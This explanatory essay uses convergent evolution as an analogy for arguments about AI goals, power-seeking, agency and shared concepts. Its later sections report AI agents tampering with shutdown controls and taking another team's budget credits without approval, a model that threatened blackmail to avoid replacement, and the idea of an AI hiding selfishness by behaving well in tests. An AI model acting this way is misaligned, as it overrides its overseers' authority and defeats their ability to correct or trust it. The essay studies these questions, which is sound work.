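# Convergent Evolution as an Analogy for AI Goals and Representations

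## What convergent evolution is and what can be inferred from it

Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a layer of light-sensitive cells at the back of a dark chamber. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple light-sensitive spot, so the lens and chamber must have evolved separately in the two lineages. This is convergent evolution, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Biologists contrast it with homology, similarity inherited from a common ancestor. One body part can show both. Bat and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs, because both groups inherited their forelimbs from the same early four-limbed animals, but convergent as wings, because flight evolved separately in each group.

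Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use convergent evolution to support instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with widely different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Others use it to support the claim that separately trained neural networks end up representing the world in much the same way. The reasoning is the same as for eyes. If unrelated lineages repeatedly evolve the same form, common ancestry can't explain it, so some pressure in their circumstances probably does, and that pressure may also act on cases nobody has seen yet. This inference works only if the origins are independent, the pressure is common to all the cases, and the supposed similarity is stated exactly, and biologists have often gotten each of these wrong.

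### Telling convergence from inheritance

Biologists start from a family tree built on evidence other than the trait in question. They mark the species that have the trait and ask where on the tree it most plausibly appeared. If every species with the trait sits on one branch, a single origin is enough to explain it. If they are scattered among relatives that lack it, either the trait arose several times or it arose once and many descendants lost it. Fossils of early members of these lineages can sometimes show which happened.

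Leaving the trait out matters because convergence can make distantly related species look closely related on the tree. Allard and Kumar's 2026 review, *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, gives two examples from early trees based on single proteins. A tree based on myoglobin grouped the harbour seal with whales and dolphins, and one based on lysozyme grouped the langur, a monkey that ferments food in its foregut, with ruminants. These errors arose because similar ways of life had led to similar changes in the proteins, which were treated as signs of shared ancestry.

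Matches can also arise by chance. Only twenty amino acids are available at each position in a protein, so unrelated species will sometimes acquire the same substitution. One scan for the genetic basis of echolocation in bats and dolphins reported signs of convergence in more than 200 places in the genome. Allard and Kumar describe how other researchers then found similar levels of "convergence" when they grouped the echolocating bats with cows. The original count meant little without an estimate of how many matches chance alone would produce.

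By the family-tree test, eyes evolved independently many times. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) cites a count of at least 49 animal lineages that independently evolved light-detecting organs, with at least five separate origins for each of six designs, from eyespots to camera eyes. But these origins were not fully independent. Flies, mice, squid and humans all carry versions of one gene, Pax6, that helps start eye development. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel switched on the mouse version in fly tissue that would not normally form an eye, and a fly's eye, with many facets, grew there. The common ancestor of these animals evidently already had the gene and light-sensitive pigments, and its descendants reused both.

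Octopuses and vertebrates evolved the camera structure of their eyes separately, and the differences between their eyes are consistent with this. Vertebrate nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot, while octopus nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina and cause no blind spot. The camera eye is therefore good evidence that optics favours a lens and a chamber in an animal that already has light-sensitive cells and a genetic switch for placing them. It is much weaker evidence that an animal starting without these would ever evolve vision.

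Identifying the selection pressure (whatever makes some variants persist or spread more than others) is often guesswork. Orgogozo complains that biologists generally cherry-pick examples of convergence and then look for an environmental feature that would explain them. Animals that live on snow are not all camouflaged, although camouflage seems the obvious explanation for the white ones. The snow flea, a springtail 1.5 millimetres long, is dark and easy to see on snow, perhaps because a dark body holds warmth and there are few predators around. Selection pressures are easier to identify when they involve optics or hydrodynamics, because physicists worked out those laws without relying on evidence from animals.

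### The crabs

Carcinisation is the evolution of a crab-like body from a longer, more lobster-like one, and it has become the popular symbol of convergent evolution. *Comparative phylomitogenomic analyses provide insights into adaptation and carcinization in Anomura* (Hwang and Jung, 2026) defines the crab-like body as having a broad fused head and thorax, a reduced abdomen folded underneath, and a more heavily calcified shell. The animals that evolved this body belong to two sister groups, the true crabs and the false crabs. The false crabs also include hermit crabs and squat lobsters, which don't look much like crabs.

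Bracken-Grissom, Cannon and colleagues (2013) reconstructed the evolutionary tree of false crabs in *A comprehensive and integrative reconstruction of evolutionary history for Anomura*, using DNA from five genes and 156 anatomical characters and covering 19 of the 20 living families. They inferred the body form of the ancestors at each fork in the tree and estimated that the crab-like form arose three times. These origins are usually identified as the king crabs, the porcelain crabs and the small family Lomisidae. In a 2021 review, *How to become a crab*, Wolfe, Luque and Bracken-Grissom estimated at least five origins among true and false crabs together.

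The evidence that a crab's body is very good for something is weaker than the example's fame implies, although the body's repeated evolution suggests that it is. Bracken-Grissom and colleagues tested whether crab-like lineages split into new species unusually fast, as they might if the form had opened up new ways of living, and initially found that they did not.

In *Morphological diversity in true and false crabs*, Braig, Haug and Haug (2024) measured how similar the body shapes of the two groups are. They traced the outline of the shield, the plate covering the front of the body, in 1,567 specimens from larvae to adults. They then converted each outline into numbers and plotted the shapes in a common space. The shapes varied most in how wide or slim the shield was. Porcelain crabs fell close to the middle and overlapped with some true crabs, while most king crabs fell far out on the slim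 side. Later-branching true and false crabs lay further from each other than early-branching ones did. The researchers concluded that the study gives no further support for convergence in the body shape of crabs.

That doesn't disprove carcinisation, because an outline seen from above leaves out the folded abdomen, which is half of what people mean by a crab. The false-crab sample was also full of hermit crabs and squat lobsters, so the two big groups could have drifted apart overall even if a few false crabs had become more like true crabs. The sample omitted the Lomisidae, one of the three supposed origins of the crab form. Still, if the shape of the shield had converged, king crabs should have fallen among the true crabs, and mostly they didn't. "Crab-like" is accurate if it means a flattened body with the tail tucked under, but the measurements don't support the stronger claim that evolution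 keeps producing the same animal.

### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have long disagreed about how far such cases generalise. The best-known statement of the dispute is *Wonderful Life* (Gould, 1989), in which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould discusses the Burgess Shale, a deposit in British Columbia with finely preserved soft-bodied animals from over 500 million years ago. Many of them fit no living group, such as Opabinia, which had five eyes and a nozzle. Gould thought nobody looking at these animals could have picked out the body plans that would survive. If survival was a matter of luck, a rerun would have left different survivors, since there are more than 17 trillion ways to pick ten designs out of a hundred.

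Gould therefore imagined winding the tape of life back to the Burgess Shale and replaying it from an identical start. He argued that "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence" would appear. Each step in history can be explained afterwards, but he held that the whole sequence is unpredictable and unrepeatable because of contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events or traits that could have been different.

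Simon Conway Morris, one of the three palaeontologists whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould was celebrating, came to the opposite view. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that the outcomes of evolution are remarkably predictable because the possibilities open to living things leave "surprisingly few choices". His evidence is a long list of convergences. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia evolved matching burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling forms. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have a counterpart in the American tropics, though not in Asia. Flight arose at least twice among the theropod dinosaurs, and he thinks possibly four times. In 2026 the University of Cambridge summarised his work as showing that even high intelligence may be a regular result of evolution, however many times it is rerun.

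Biologists can't replay the Cambrian, but they can run a small version of that experiment with bacteria. In February 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single genotype and put them in identical flasks with a limited supply of glucose. Every day, according to *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015), researchers move one per cent of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells go through about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive. By 2015 the populations had passed 60,000 generations. Lenski wanted to know how repeatable evolution is, so he gave all twelve populations the same conditions. With fewer populations, he couldn't have measured how much they varied.

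The populations evolved similarly in many ways. They improved quickly at first and then more slowly. Orgogozo lists two genes, *pykF* and *nadR*, as cases where separate populations adapted to the glucose-poor medium through mutations in the same gene. Several populations, though not all, evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than before.

The exception was one population that, after more than 30,000 generations, began to feed on citrate. Citrate had been in the medium all along, but *E. coli* generally can't use it when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's laboratory, wanted to find out why only one population had evolved this ability. It might have needed only a single very rare mutation, which could have occurred at any time, or it might have depended on an earlier change. To test this, he restarted thousands of populations from cells frozen at different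 points in that population's history. Blount, Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that no citrate users appeared among more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among a similar number descended from the first 15,000 generations. Citrate users did appear in replays from later samples, significantly more often. By about generation 20,000, the population had acquired some mutation that made it possible to evolve citrate use, but that mutation had not been selected for any effect on citrate use.

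This seems to support Gould, and Blount and his colleagues presented it that way. Conway Morris registers "a mild protest", pointing out that most other microbes can use citrate and that wild *E. coli* sometimes can too, with genes carried on plasmids (small rings of DNA that pass between bacteria). He concludes that the contingency is genuine "but of only parochial relevance". He is right about the microbes, but he has changed the question from whether this population would evolve the ability to use citrate to whether some bacterium somewhere would. Much of the dispute comes down to this choice of scale, since Gould's prediction concerned one peculiar outcome in one replay, while Conway Morris's concerns a kind of outcome that any of many lineages might reach.

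The experiment also gives some evidence about which traits repeat. Lenski's laboratory took one genotype from each of the twelve evolved populations, founded three new populations from each, and let all 36 adapt to a different nutrient. Travisano and colleagues reported in 1995 that the 36 reached similar fitness regardless of their history. Cell size, which mattered less to survival, depended much more on history and chance.

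The experiment does not settle which man is right about the history of life. Its twelve populations started genetically identical and lived in identical flasks, so they had far more in common than any two wild lineages, which made similar outcomes more likely. Sixty thousand generations is also a short time for large differences to evolve.

A lack of convergence is not necessarily evidence for contingency, as Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) argue in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*. They studied ten lineages of small fish that had independently colonised springs full of toxic hydrogen sulfide, and for each of the 45 possible pairs they counted the genes whose activity had shifted in a convergent way. Pairs converged more when their springs were similar in other respects, such as water chemistry and climate, but close relatives converged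 no more than distant ones. An observer who treated all ten habitats as the same would have attributed the remaining differences to chance, even though much of the variation followed from differences between the springs.

### Attractors, basins and what a trait depends on

*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) uses terms from the study of dynamical systems to describe the streamlined body that sharks and dolphins share. This body is an attractor, a form toward which selection pulls. Its basin is the set of starting points from which selection pulls that way. The pressure comes from the physics of moving through water and the need to move fast while using little energy. An animal has to be in the basin before the pressure will take it to the attractor, and the paper's conditions for being in this basin include having a backbone and hunting fish in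 a certain way.

The second condition shows how hard it is to define the basin's limits. Lobsters hunt in water and look nothing like dolphins, which fits the condition. But *Phylliroe*, a swimming sea slug, has evolved a rather fish-like body without a backbone. Either the basin is wider than it seemed or the slug's resemblance is too loose to count, and deciding which requires defining the shape.

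Frequency alone is weak evidence that a trait evolved convergently. Kulveit and Hadshar note that hooves are common but treat them as inherited from one ancestor. That many animals have hooves shows that hooves do no great harm, but not that separate lineages would repeatedly evolve them.

Trees combine both patterns. The blog essay *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)* explains that trees are scattered across the family tree of plants among plants that aren't trees, so a maple and a mulberry may well descend from a common ancestor that wasn't a tree. Growing tall and woody is a convergent trait. Yet every tree is a vascular plant, with internal tissue for carrying water and nutrients, and vascular plants seem to have arisen only once, over 420 million years ago. The earliest vascular plants were not trees, so it can't be that the first one was a tree and most of its descendants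 lost the trait.

So trees were close to inevitable once vascular plants existed, but it is much less clear that they were inevitable once plants existed. The convergence depended on the origin of vascular plants, which was itself contingent. Mosses might have stayed low forever, or some plant might have grown tall in a form that nobody would recognise as a tree. The answer also depends on how a tree is defined. If a tree must have a trunk that thickens each year and forms rings, tree ferns and palms don't count, and the only living trees are seed plants, which are a narrower group than vascular plants and originated later.

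It is therefore more useful to ask what a convergent trait depends on than whether it is convergent or contingent. Conway Morris acknowledges that this could lead to an "indefinite regress": birds were likely to evolve once theropods existed, but how likely were theropods? He answers that an older group of reptiles also produced theropod-like animals, so that step was repeatable too. The regress can continue this way for a while, but it ends in things that happened once, such as the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend, and he concedes that their origins remain obscure. A single origin is weak evidence either way, because the step may have been a fluke, or it may have been easy and the first lineage to take it left no room for a second.

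### Intelligence as a worked case

Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows make tools, and octopuses in aquariums open jars. Kulveit and Hadshar count primates, the crow family, whales and dolphins, and elephants among the lineages that evolved some form of higher intelligence, but they warn that the list depends on thresholds and definitions.

Some of these cases are much more independent than others. The chimpanzee and human lineages split only about six or seven million years ago, so most of what the two minds share is homology, meaning it was inherited from a common ancestor, and apes hardly count as a separate origin. The lineages leading to humans and crows split roughly 320 million years ago. Their common ancestor already had a forebrain, but the forebrain grew larger in birds without developing the layered cortex that mammals have. Octopuses are the most distantly related to humans of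 the three, and most of their nerve cells are in their arms.

The selection pressure these animals shared is much less certain. One hypothesis that Kulveit and Hadshar discuss is a social arms race. If an animal only has to model a fixed environment, a bigger brain soon stops being worth having, but an environment made up of other clever animals keeps getting harder to model. All the animals on their list are social, but octopuses are also clever, and they mostly live alone and die young. Either something else made octopuses clever, or "intelligence" refers to more than one trait.

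In their 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used these animals to examine a popular argument that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, competent engineers should be able to produce it too. A selection effect weakens this argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, all beings who ask about it will live on such planets and find that it evolved in their own lineage. They would find the same if intelligence evolved easily, so we can't infer from the existence of human intelligence alone whether it was easy or hard to evolve.

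Cleverness in other lineages can be evidence about how easily it evolves, because humans could have existed without clever octopuses. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten suitable lineages besides our own. On an "easy" hypothesis, each has a one in ten chance of becoming clever, and on a "hard" one, the chance is one in a million. The probability of finding at least one clever lineage among the ten is then about 65 per cent if "easy" is true and 0.001 per cent if "hard" is true. One genuine case therefore favours "easy" by a factor of about 65,000, whereas the human case has a factor of one and so favours neither hypothesis.

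Octopuses support a weaker inference, because they are evidence only about the steps that came after their lineage split from ours. Humans and octopuses inherited earlier features, including nerve cells, from a common ancestor, so the selection effect still applies to them. None of these animals has developed human-like science or language, so those steps have happened only once, in the observers' own lineage.

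Shulman and Bostrom also leave open a dispute about how such reasoning should work. The self-indication assumption says that one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Human existence then counts in favour of the view that intelligence evolves easily, and the objection fails. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, one reasons as though drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. The objection then keeps much of its force, so the case for that view depends more on the evidence from crows and octopuses.

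In 2012, evolution was one of the few sources of evidence about whether engineers could build capable AI. Developers have since trained large neural networks by gradually adjusting their numerical weights to reduce errors, and the resulting systems hold conversations, write working software and prove new theorems. This evidence is free of selection effects, because people would have been here to observe the networks even if they had failed. We therefore no longer need evidence from crows and octopuses to judge whether engineers can build capable AI.

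The networks provide much less evidence about how readily intelligence evolves from scratch, because most of the large ones learned from text that humans wrote and so are a poor substitute for another independent origin. The animals are still the only known intelligent minds that did not learn from human writing, and we have few of them to help us distinguish traits that come with intelligence from those that come only with being a primate.

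## Whether different AI systems tend toward the same goals and toward agency

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues for shared goals using the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro assumes only that the robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal and that it is powerful enough to have many options. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. Extra computing power and energy would help it win, so it will try to get them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process. Improving its own software would help even more, because every later game would benefit. But a careless change could alter its goal, which would make it win fewer games, so it will protect its current goal.

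Omohundro also expected such systems to become more consistent than animals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and money without ending up better off. Evolution and markets remove weaknesses like this only when a competitor is already exploiting them. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses that no rival has found yet.

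*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the usual version of the argument that different AI systems would tend to pursue some of the same goals. Bostrom first argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system might have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. We could still predict some of what it would do, because certain intermediate goals improve the chances of achieving almost any final goal. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

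He attaches conditions to these. A program that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals survives. An agent that can consult reliable experts may not need to become more intelligent. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because people don't have a drive to fill in tax returns even though doing so serves most people's goals.

Bostrom's agent works out from its goal that it should stay in existence, so even the first such agent could do this without evolution. Animals avoid death because those that didn't left fewer descendants, a process that requires a population, reproduction, inheritance and many generations. Bostrom writes that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, whereas an AI need not care about any of them for their own sake.

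Biologists see the same form in many lineages and infer a pressure, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom start from the pressure, which is that some means serve many ends, and predict what agents that don't exist yet will do. This is a legitimate way to argue. Someone who knew enough hydrodynamics could have predicted the shape that sharks and dolphins share without having seen either. But the prediction is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and the theory of AI systems' goals is much younger than hydrodynamics.

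### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states. It is off in one of them and has to stay on to reach the other three. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best three times in four.

The exact distribution hardly matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the largest reward in six of them, and a state that requires staying on gets it in the other 18.

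Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, in environments with certain symmetries, at least half of the ways of shuffling any set of rewards among the states make it best to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three-quarters for one small environment. The share can grow with the number of states an agent could reach by staying on. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

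The 2019 paper defines power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. In the four-state example, an agent that is off gets the shutdown reward, which averages 0.5. An agent that is on can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75.

The three-to-one ratio depends on how one counts outcomes, though. If the agent could leave the world in any of three conditions before switching off, there would be six end states, and shutdown would be best half the time.

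The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examines what random goals imply when an agent might care about any feature of an outcome, including how it came about. Gallow first separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most people don't try to become one because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. Gallow also proves that in any one-off choice between two options, randomly drawn desires are as likely to favour one as the other. In the four-state example, staying on has an advantage only because the agent can later choose among A, B and C. If it had no say in which of them it reached, it would be comparing the average of three random rewards with a fourth random reward, and neither is more likely to be higher.

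Gallow accepts that random desires favour options that lead to more choices, but this isn't the same as favouring survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. The safe option leads to no further choices, so most of the possible plans begin with roulette, and an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow finds good support for only one of Bostrom's five intermediate goals, preserving one's present desires. An agent that changes its desires may later choose something it doesn't want now.

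All these calculations draw goals at random, which no developer does. Gallow grants that training a system for a task probably makes it more likely to want that task than an arbitrary alternative. Turner and colleagues concede that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an attempt by Krakovna and Kramár to account for the effect of training. Training rules out many goals but leaves a set that would all have produced the same behaviour during training. Krakovna and Kramár argue that an agent with a goal from that set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The argument should weaken if developers include shutdown in the training and so rule out goals that favour resisting it.

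*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent can also have several final goals at once. Staying on might help it fetch the coffee but conflict with doing what its owner asks. The theorems therefore describe what to expect from an agent whose goals we know nothing about. For a trained agent, we need to know whether training has given it goals for which the benefits of staying on outweigh the drawbacks.

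### Why developers build agents

A system that only answers questions has no plans that a shutdown would interrupt. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents will tend to replace such systems anyway, partly for commercial reasons. If a system only recommends trades or drafts replies, a person has to read each one and act on it, which is slow and expensive. A competitor who lets the system act on its own will often be faster and cheaper.

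The other reason is that choosing actions can make a system more capable, even at answering questions. It can choose which calculations to run, which data to look at and which examples to learn from. Suppose it has to find which of 1,000 temperatures is the lowest at which a material fails. It can finish in ten tests if it chooses them itself, halving the range each time, but it will usually need hundreds if it gets the results in random order. So even a developer who wanted only good answers would have a reason to build a system that acts.

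The AI products of late 2026 fit both parts of the argument. Leading developers sell agents that write and deploy software, browse the web and carry out long tasks for users. The strongest systems also decide what to search for, how long to work on a problem and when to test their own code. The similarity among these agents is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because a few companies built them with similar methods and data while watching one another.

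To resist this trend, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025 that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could also check actions proposed by agents. Gwern's argument implies that such a system would compete at a disadvantage and that its owners would be tempted to turn it into an agent, though it doesn't show that a Scientist AI is impossible. The owners could repeatedly ask the system which action is most likely to bring about some result and carry out the answer, which would make the whole arrangement an agent even if the part that answers the questions is not.

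Animals give some reason to doubt that the pull toward agency is strong everywhere. Kulveit and Hadshar observe that many animals show goal-directed behaviour but few are strongly agentic, since predicting what an animal will do usually requires knowing its instincts and habits as well as its goal. They guess that pursuing goals consistently takes a lot of information processing, which often isn't worth it. Bostrom mentions an extreme case, the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

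Processing costs money in AI too, so a company may find it cheaper to train an agent in reliable habits than to have it reason from its goal every time. This cost also counts against Omohundro's expectation that AIs would remove all their inconsistencies. Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by keeping some of them if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. But users pay for finished work, which rewards AI agents for persisting through long tasks, unlike animals that live fixed to a rock.

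### Natural selection or domestication

Another argument for expecting self-preserving AI does depend on evolution. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made it in 2023, and *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, describes and disputes it. Natural selection needs only variation, differences in success, and inheritance. AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers carry features of successful systems into later ones. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents, and he concludes that selfish agents will spread, as they usually do in nature.

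Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI meets that test because developers decide which systems to build, release and retire. GPT-5, for example, did not arise because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals in the wild. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

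They don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records. The comparison is less reassuring for AI because a disposition to resist shutdown, unlike a plane crash, might go unnoticed until it matters. They quote Darwin's remark that a breeder can act "only on external and visible characters".

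One objection is that an AI that knew what its developers were selecting for could hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that the AI would have to be selfish already to hide anything, so the objection assumes what it should prove. This reply is fair against Hendrycks, who needs selection to produce the selfishness, but it fails against Bostrom, who has another source for it. An agent bred purely to finish its tasks could work out that retraining might stop it from finishing them, and behave well in tests for that reason. Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside in their paper, but their point about breeding still bears on it indirectly, because breeders have some influence over which goals an agent ends up with.

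In a later essay on instrumental convergence for Human Progress, Boudry argued that no chess program resists a reboot when it is about to deliver checkmate, because its goal doesn't extend beyond the game. He suggested that developers could similarly give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that always yield to new instructions. Boudry is right about chess programs, and Bostrom's argument also starts from a goal that extends into the future. But writing down a limited goal is easier than training one into an agent that works on a project for days, and it takes testing to find out whether developers have succeeded.

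### An experiment with blocked tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten language models as agents on seven realistic computing tasks. In one, the agent had to submit some analyses before its virtual machine went out of service. It could ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it had to deal with a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without the required approval. The tasks therefore cover both self-preservation and resource acquisition, although the agent would be preserving a machine or a piece of work, not the model itself.

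Each task came in eight versions that differed in one respect at a time, and each model attempted every version three times, which made 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions had very different effects:

| Change to the task | Compared with | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
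|---|---|---|
| Approved route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Rules made vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added | Critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

These results are some evidence of means-end reasoning. The models took the forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs when nothing else would finish the task, compared with 4 of 210 when the approved route was open. They almost never took a shortcut that was allowed but useless. In 74 of the 83 cases that an audit confirmed, the agent had tried the approved route first. Higher stakes had no effect, but this result is not very informative because the approved route was open in those versions, so the agents had no need to cheat.

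Even so, every agent was pursuing a user's task, so the experiment doesn't show that agents with different final goals would converge. The models also behaved differently under the same pressure. When the approved route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. If AI systems do tend toward taking resources in this way, training can evidently keep a model from doing so, at least on short tasks like these.

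Unclear instructions explain part of the behaviour, since vague rules increased it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown while doing simple maths problems. A follow-up analysis attributed much of that to ambiguity about what the models were supposed to do. Ambiguity can't fully explain the new results, because the rules in the blocked version clearly prohibited the shortcut. When the researchers repeated that version with the two Gemini models on three tasks, though, a reminder of the policy reduced the number of runs in which the models took the shortcut from 13 of 18 to four.

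Boudry thinks imitation is a better explanation. In one widely discussed test, Anthropic's model Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. It discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Boudry thinks Claude was continuing a story in which every detail pointed toward blackmail. If he is right, the model inherited self-preservation from humans, who evolved it and wrote about it in the texts the model learned from. That would make it more like homology than convergence. Bostrom had listed inheritance from a human template as a separate way to predict an AI's motives, though he was thinking of copied brains.

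The new experiment counts against the more dramatic version of this explanation, because existential framing did not make shortcuts more common. But human writing also contains many stories of employees who break a rule to meet a deadline and sort it out with the finance department afterwards, and GLM-5.1 described its transfer in similar terms. Later training may also contribute. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback, though an expressed preference doesn't establish a motive. Researchers can't properly separate reasoning from imitation without a capable office agent that never learned from human writing, which nobody has.

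### Removing what a trait depends on

If a dangerous trait keeps recurring, testing for it and discarding the systems that have it could fail, because the tests might miss one. Similarly, someone who wanted to prevent trees 425 million years ago could have uprooted every woody plant above a certain height, but a single fast-growing plant that escaped notice would have been enough to defeat the plan. Stopping vascular plants from spreading would have been more reliable, since trees depended on them.

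The same approach might work for situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and to tell whether it is in training or in use. If this ability depends on the model learning from the consequences of its actions, as has been suggested, developers could prevent it by removing that feedback. That dependence is doubtful, because a model could also learn a good deal about its situation by reading about how developers test AI.

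Self-preservation seems to depend on having a goal that extends past the shutdown and a means of preventing the shutdown. Developers can remove the means fairly easily by denying the agent access to the controls. They can also make resistance less useful. In the repeated runs with the Gemini models, an approved way to report being stuck reduced shortcuts exactly as much as the policy reminder did. Preventing trees by stopping the evolution of vascular plants would also have prevented wheat. Similarly, developers will find it much harder to give up long-term goals and learning from experience, because these are a large part of what makes agents worth building.

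## Whether AI models form the same concepts and representations

An AI can pursue a goal or obey a rule only in terms of concepts it has. A company that tells an AI not to hurt people relies on the AI to have a concept of a person much like ours. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that AI systems may well acquire such concepts without being designed to, because the physical world favours certain concepts over others.

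A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would find and use. One of Wentworth's examples is a gear. It contains a huge number of atoms, but we need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox, because noise swamps the motions of individual atoms before they can affect anything far away. Wentworth hypothesizes that most physical systems have small summaries like this, that these are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

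If he is right, alignment becomes easier. People care about trees and other people, and nobody knows how to define either in terms of particles. Developers wouldn't need such definitions if they could find the AI's own concept of a person and refer to that. They would still have to make the AI care about people, since a system can understand a concept perfectly and be indifferent to the things it describes.

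Like Omohundro and Bostrom, Wentworth starts from a pressure and predicts what it will produce. His is the need to predict distant things with limited memory. In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, he agreed with a reader that the hypothesis is connected to instrumental convergence, because information relevant to many things in many places is probably relevant to whatever a particular agent wants.

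### When one learner's concept must appear in another's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns part of this idea into a theorem. A latent is a quantity that a learner infers rather than observes, such as the temperature of a gas. The paper calls a latent natural if it meets two conditions. Once we know the latent, seeing some parts of the system must not help us predict the others. We must also be able to infer the latent from any one part. Temperature roughly meets both conditions for well-separated chunks of a gas, because the chunks have the same temperature and their molecules otherwise move independently.

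For example, suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 40 times. We treat the first 20 tosses and the last 20 as the two parts of the system. The first 20 tosses don't help predict the last 20 if the kind of coin is already known. Someone who sees only one set of 20 can guess the kind from whether most were heads, and will be wrong less than once in 100,000 times. The kind of coin therefore very nearly meets the conditions for a natural latent.

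Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the tosses, and each has a latent that fully explains the connection between the two sets. The theorem implies that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Bob might keep track of the coin's exact weight and the mint it came from, but anyone who knew everything Bob tracked could work out the kind of coin, because Bob's latent must account for whatever the two sets of tosses have in common, and that includes the kind of coin. If Bob's latent is natural too, the two latents determine each other. The guarantee weakens only gradually when the conditions hold approximately.

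Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can't get this guarantee in any other way. Suppose each part is a single toss. The two tosses now match 82 per cent of the time. Alice explains this by the kind of coin, while Bob thinks that the first toss is fair and that the second copies it 82 per cent of the time. They make identical predictions, so no number of such pairs could show which of them is right. But Bob's latent is just the result of the first toss, and someone who knew only that would get the kind of coin wrong one time in ten. Alice's concept fails the second condition because one toss doesn't reveal the kind of coin, so Bob can predict the tosses equally well without it.

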